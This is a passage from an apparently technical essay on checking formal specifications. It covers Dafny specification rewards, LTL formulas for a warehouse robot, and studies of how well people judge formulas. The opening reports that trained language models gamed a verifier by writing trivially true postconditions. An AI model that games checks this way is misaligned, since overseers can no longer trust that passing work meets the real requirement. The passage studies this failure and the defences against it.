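The models learned to write specifications that almost any program would meet. Some postconditions were always true, such as "500 is at most 5,000", "abc" equals "abc", or statements of the form "A or true". In a less obvious case, the program had to find the cell marked "p" in a grid. The specification required only that each coordinate of the answer lie between −1 and the edge of the grid, not that the cell contain a "p".

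Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for strength, based on a reference specification for each program. To earn it, a specification has to meet two conditions, which the Dafny verifier checks:

1. It allows every input that the reference allows.
2. For those inputs, its postcondition implies the reference's postcondition.

On 512 held-out programs, the smallest and largest models scored as follows:

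| Model size | Reward for strength | Passes the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | no | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | yes | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion parameters | no | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | yes | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Without the added reward, the smallest model passed the verifier as often as the largest, although its specifications were much weaker. This difference would not be visible from the pass rate alone. The added reward helped both models but led to more failed proofs. Even with it, at least 30% of the large model's outputs passed the verifier without being shown to match the reference.

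The repair also depends on the references, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote without case-by-case human review. Claude derived them from the programs, so a bug in a program can become part of its reference. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tests for this failure by giving a language model an English requirement and faulty code, without mentioning the fault, and asking for a specification. When the faulty code passes, the paper classes the specification as "misled" if it follows the code instead of the requirement, and as "weak" if it constrains the code too little to expose the bug.

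Delgrange's proposal to let a language model revise the warehouse specification could run into the same problem. If the language model only has to eliminate the verifier's counterexamples, it can easily do so by removing the delivery requirement.

### Testing for trivial satisfaction

Some weak formulas are easy to catch automatically. Quansah and Bonnah's checks for satisfiability and non-triviality would remove "A or true" but not "G not c", because some runs satisfy "G not c" and others violate it.

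A vacuity check replaces part of a formula and tests whether the verdict for a given policy could change. For a parked robot, (F d) implies (G not c) is true even if "false" replaces G not c, so the verdict does not depend on collisions and the check would flag the formula. It would not flag G not c on its own, because the verdict for that formula does depend on whether a collision occurs. That formula is missing a requirement, and replacing the parts it already has cannot reveal the omission.

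A more useful test for the delivery task is to verify a policy that does nothing. The parked robot gets 1.0 under G not c, the implication and the weak-until formula, (not c) W d, so all three fail the test. The test takes one extra run of the model checker and no training. An engineer can add other policies that should clearly fail, such as one that drives in circles. The test cannot confirm that the rest of the formula is right. For example, the parked robot gets 0 under both the until and always readings, so the test cannot distinguish them.

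### Runs that must pass or fail

An engineer can also write down a few runs, decide which of them count as a success, and compare those decisions with the formula. Suppose the warehouse manager wants the always reading. The table shows which runs satisfy it and which satisfy four formulas that a translator might produce instead:

| Run | (F d) and (G not c) | (not c) U d | G not c | (F d) implies (G not c) | (not c) W d |
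|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers, never collides | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Collides, then delivers | no | no | no | no | no |
| Stays in the dock forever | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Delivers, then collides | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Collides, never delivers | no | no | no | yes | no |

Most people would think of the first two runs, but these do not distinguish any of the five formulas. Adding the parked robot and the collision after delivery exposes all four wrong formulas.

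The most useful examples here are runs that should fail. In the run-based test by English and colleagues, the formulas from the best system gave the right answer for 71.4% of the warehouse runs that should pass and 74.8% of those that should fail, but for both runs of a pair in only 46.2% of cases. These figures imply that no formula got both runs wrong, so every faulty formula gave the same answer twice. About a quarter of all the formulas accepted both runs, and these would have passed a test made up only of successful runs.

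Software engineers can use real bugs in the same way. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real faults from large Java projects. These included some that Daikon, an older tool for inferring specifications, had missed. The paper presents this result as promising, and it does show that the postconditions were not trivial, but they also missed seven in eight of the known faults.

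### Can people tell whether a formula is right?

Bayat and colleagues translate the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. Research on how people learn the logic gives this safeguard some support. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students and researchers on translating between English and LTL in both directions, and on judging whether particular runs satisfy a formula. Participants made the most errors when translating English into LTL, so reading a formula seems to be easier than writing one. Researchers with previous experience of LTL made mistakes similar to the students'.

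Besides understanding the words, the user has to judge whether every run that satisfies the formula would be acceptable, and people are poor at this. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with a specification for one team's movements. The participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win and, if not, whether the specification ruled out all plans or allowed a losing one.

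On average, the participants were right in 45% of cases. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. The participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which a safety check most needs to catch.

Translating the specification into English did not help significantly, although participants preferred the English version to the formula. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when wrong as when right. The task was new to everyone, and mistakes had little consequence for the participants, so professionals might do better with a system they know. The formulas were also short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

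*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up on whether active learning would help, with or without feedback. Accuracy was 65% overall, with no significant difference between these two conditions and a third without active learning.

People answer more accurately when the question is easier, at least with a clearer notation. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), participants saw a formula and chose the matching English instruction from four options. They were right 65.0% of the time with ordinary formulas and 86.3% of the time with a notation that splits a task into levels. Both figures are probably too high for typical users, because the analysis excluded people with low accuracy.

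Asking users only to confirm a translation is therefore a weak safeguard. "If the robot eventually delivers, it never collides" sounds fine to a user who expects it to be right. Siu and colleagues suggest letting people choose between several specifications and showing example runs next to the formula. For the delivery task, the program could display the question, "The robot delivers the package and then hits a shelf. Is that a success?" The user can answer without knowing formal logic, and the answer shows whether they meant the until reading or the always reading.

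### Comparing independent translations

A program can find such questions automatically by requesting several translations and searching for a run on which they disagree. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) uses disagreement to filter out errors without a reference answer. A language model expresses the same intent separately in two formal languages, and the method accepts the specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

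How much this helps depends on whether the two translations tend to contain the same mistakes. Suppose each translation has a 10% chance of dropping "deliver" and is otherwise correct. If the errors are independent, both translations are correct in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so about 1.2% of the accepted specifications are wrong. If the mistake always appears in both translations or neither, the method accepts everything and 10% are wrong, as with a single translation.

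The paper warns that language models often make correlated errors, and that choosing the most common answer can reinforce a shared mistake. An ambiguous sentence is a likely cause. If nine out of ten translators choose the "until" reading of "while avoiding collisions", their agreement shows the engineer how people usually read the sentence, but not what this manager wants. Two equivalent formulas can also use the same faulty labelling function and so miss the same collisions.

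### A second property for the verifier

The most direct answer to the objection is to give the verifier an extra property that is not used to train the learner. This property need not describe the whole task. For the delivery robot, "F d with a probability of at least 0.95" is enough to reject the parked robot, whatever is wrong with the shared formula. A colleague who has read only the English sentence should write the extra property, since someone who has seen the formula may repeat its omissions.

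Two earlier experiments support the idea, although neither was designed to test it. Amir and colleagues found faults in nearly all of their 780 navigation networks because the verifier's properties did not come from the reward. In the hardware experiment in *Natural Synthesis*, a verifier that used only the translated specification would have approved an average of eight circuits that did not meet the original.

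The extra property brings back some of the disagreement that a shared specification was meant to remove. If the colleague adds a deadline of 10 steps, the long aisle fails, and someone has to decide whether the deadline or the shared formula is wrong. This is manageable if the engineer responds to a failure by rechecking both formulas. If the engineer keeps adjusting the shared formula and retraining until the extra property passes, that property becomes part of the training process and loses much of its value as an independent check.

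### The case for an explicit formula

Defenders of the shared specification can reply that writing the reward and the property separately exposes only mistakes that the engineer makes in one and not the other. An engineer who forgets that the robot must return to its dock will omit this from both. Even when the two disagree, as they did over the step penalty in the aisle example, the engineer does not learn which one is wrong.

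Engineers can also check a formula before any training takes place. They can use a solver to check whether every run that satisfies G not c contains a delivery, and the solver will return the parked robot as a counterexample. Learned reward models allow no comparable check. Li and colleagues needed a full training run and access to the true reward to discover that their learned reward for whole robot-arm tasks was misleading. Hand-written rewards fall between the two, since Knox and colleagues found serious flaws in published driving rewards using only arithmetic.

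The human studies weaken this reply because they give little reason to trust that someone will notice a mistake by reading the formula. The formula's advantage therefore lies mainly in the tests that a program can run on it, which take little effort. For Cowbell Packing, an engineer could have given the Dafny verifier a program that always returns 0 before training began, and the verifier's approval would have shown that the contract was too weak.
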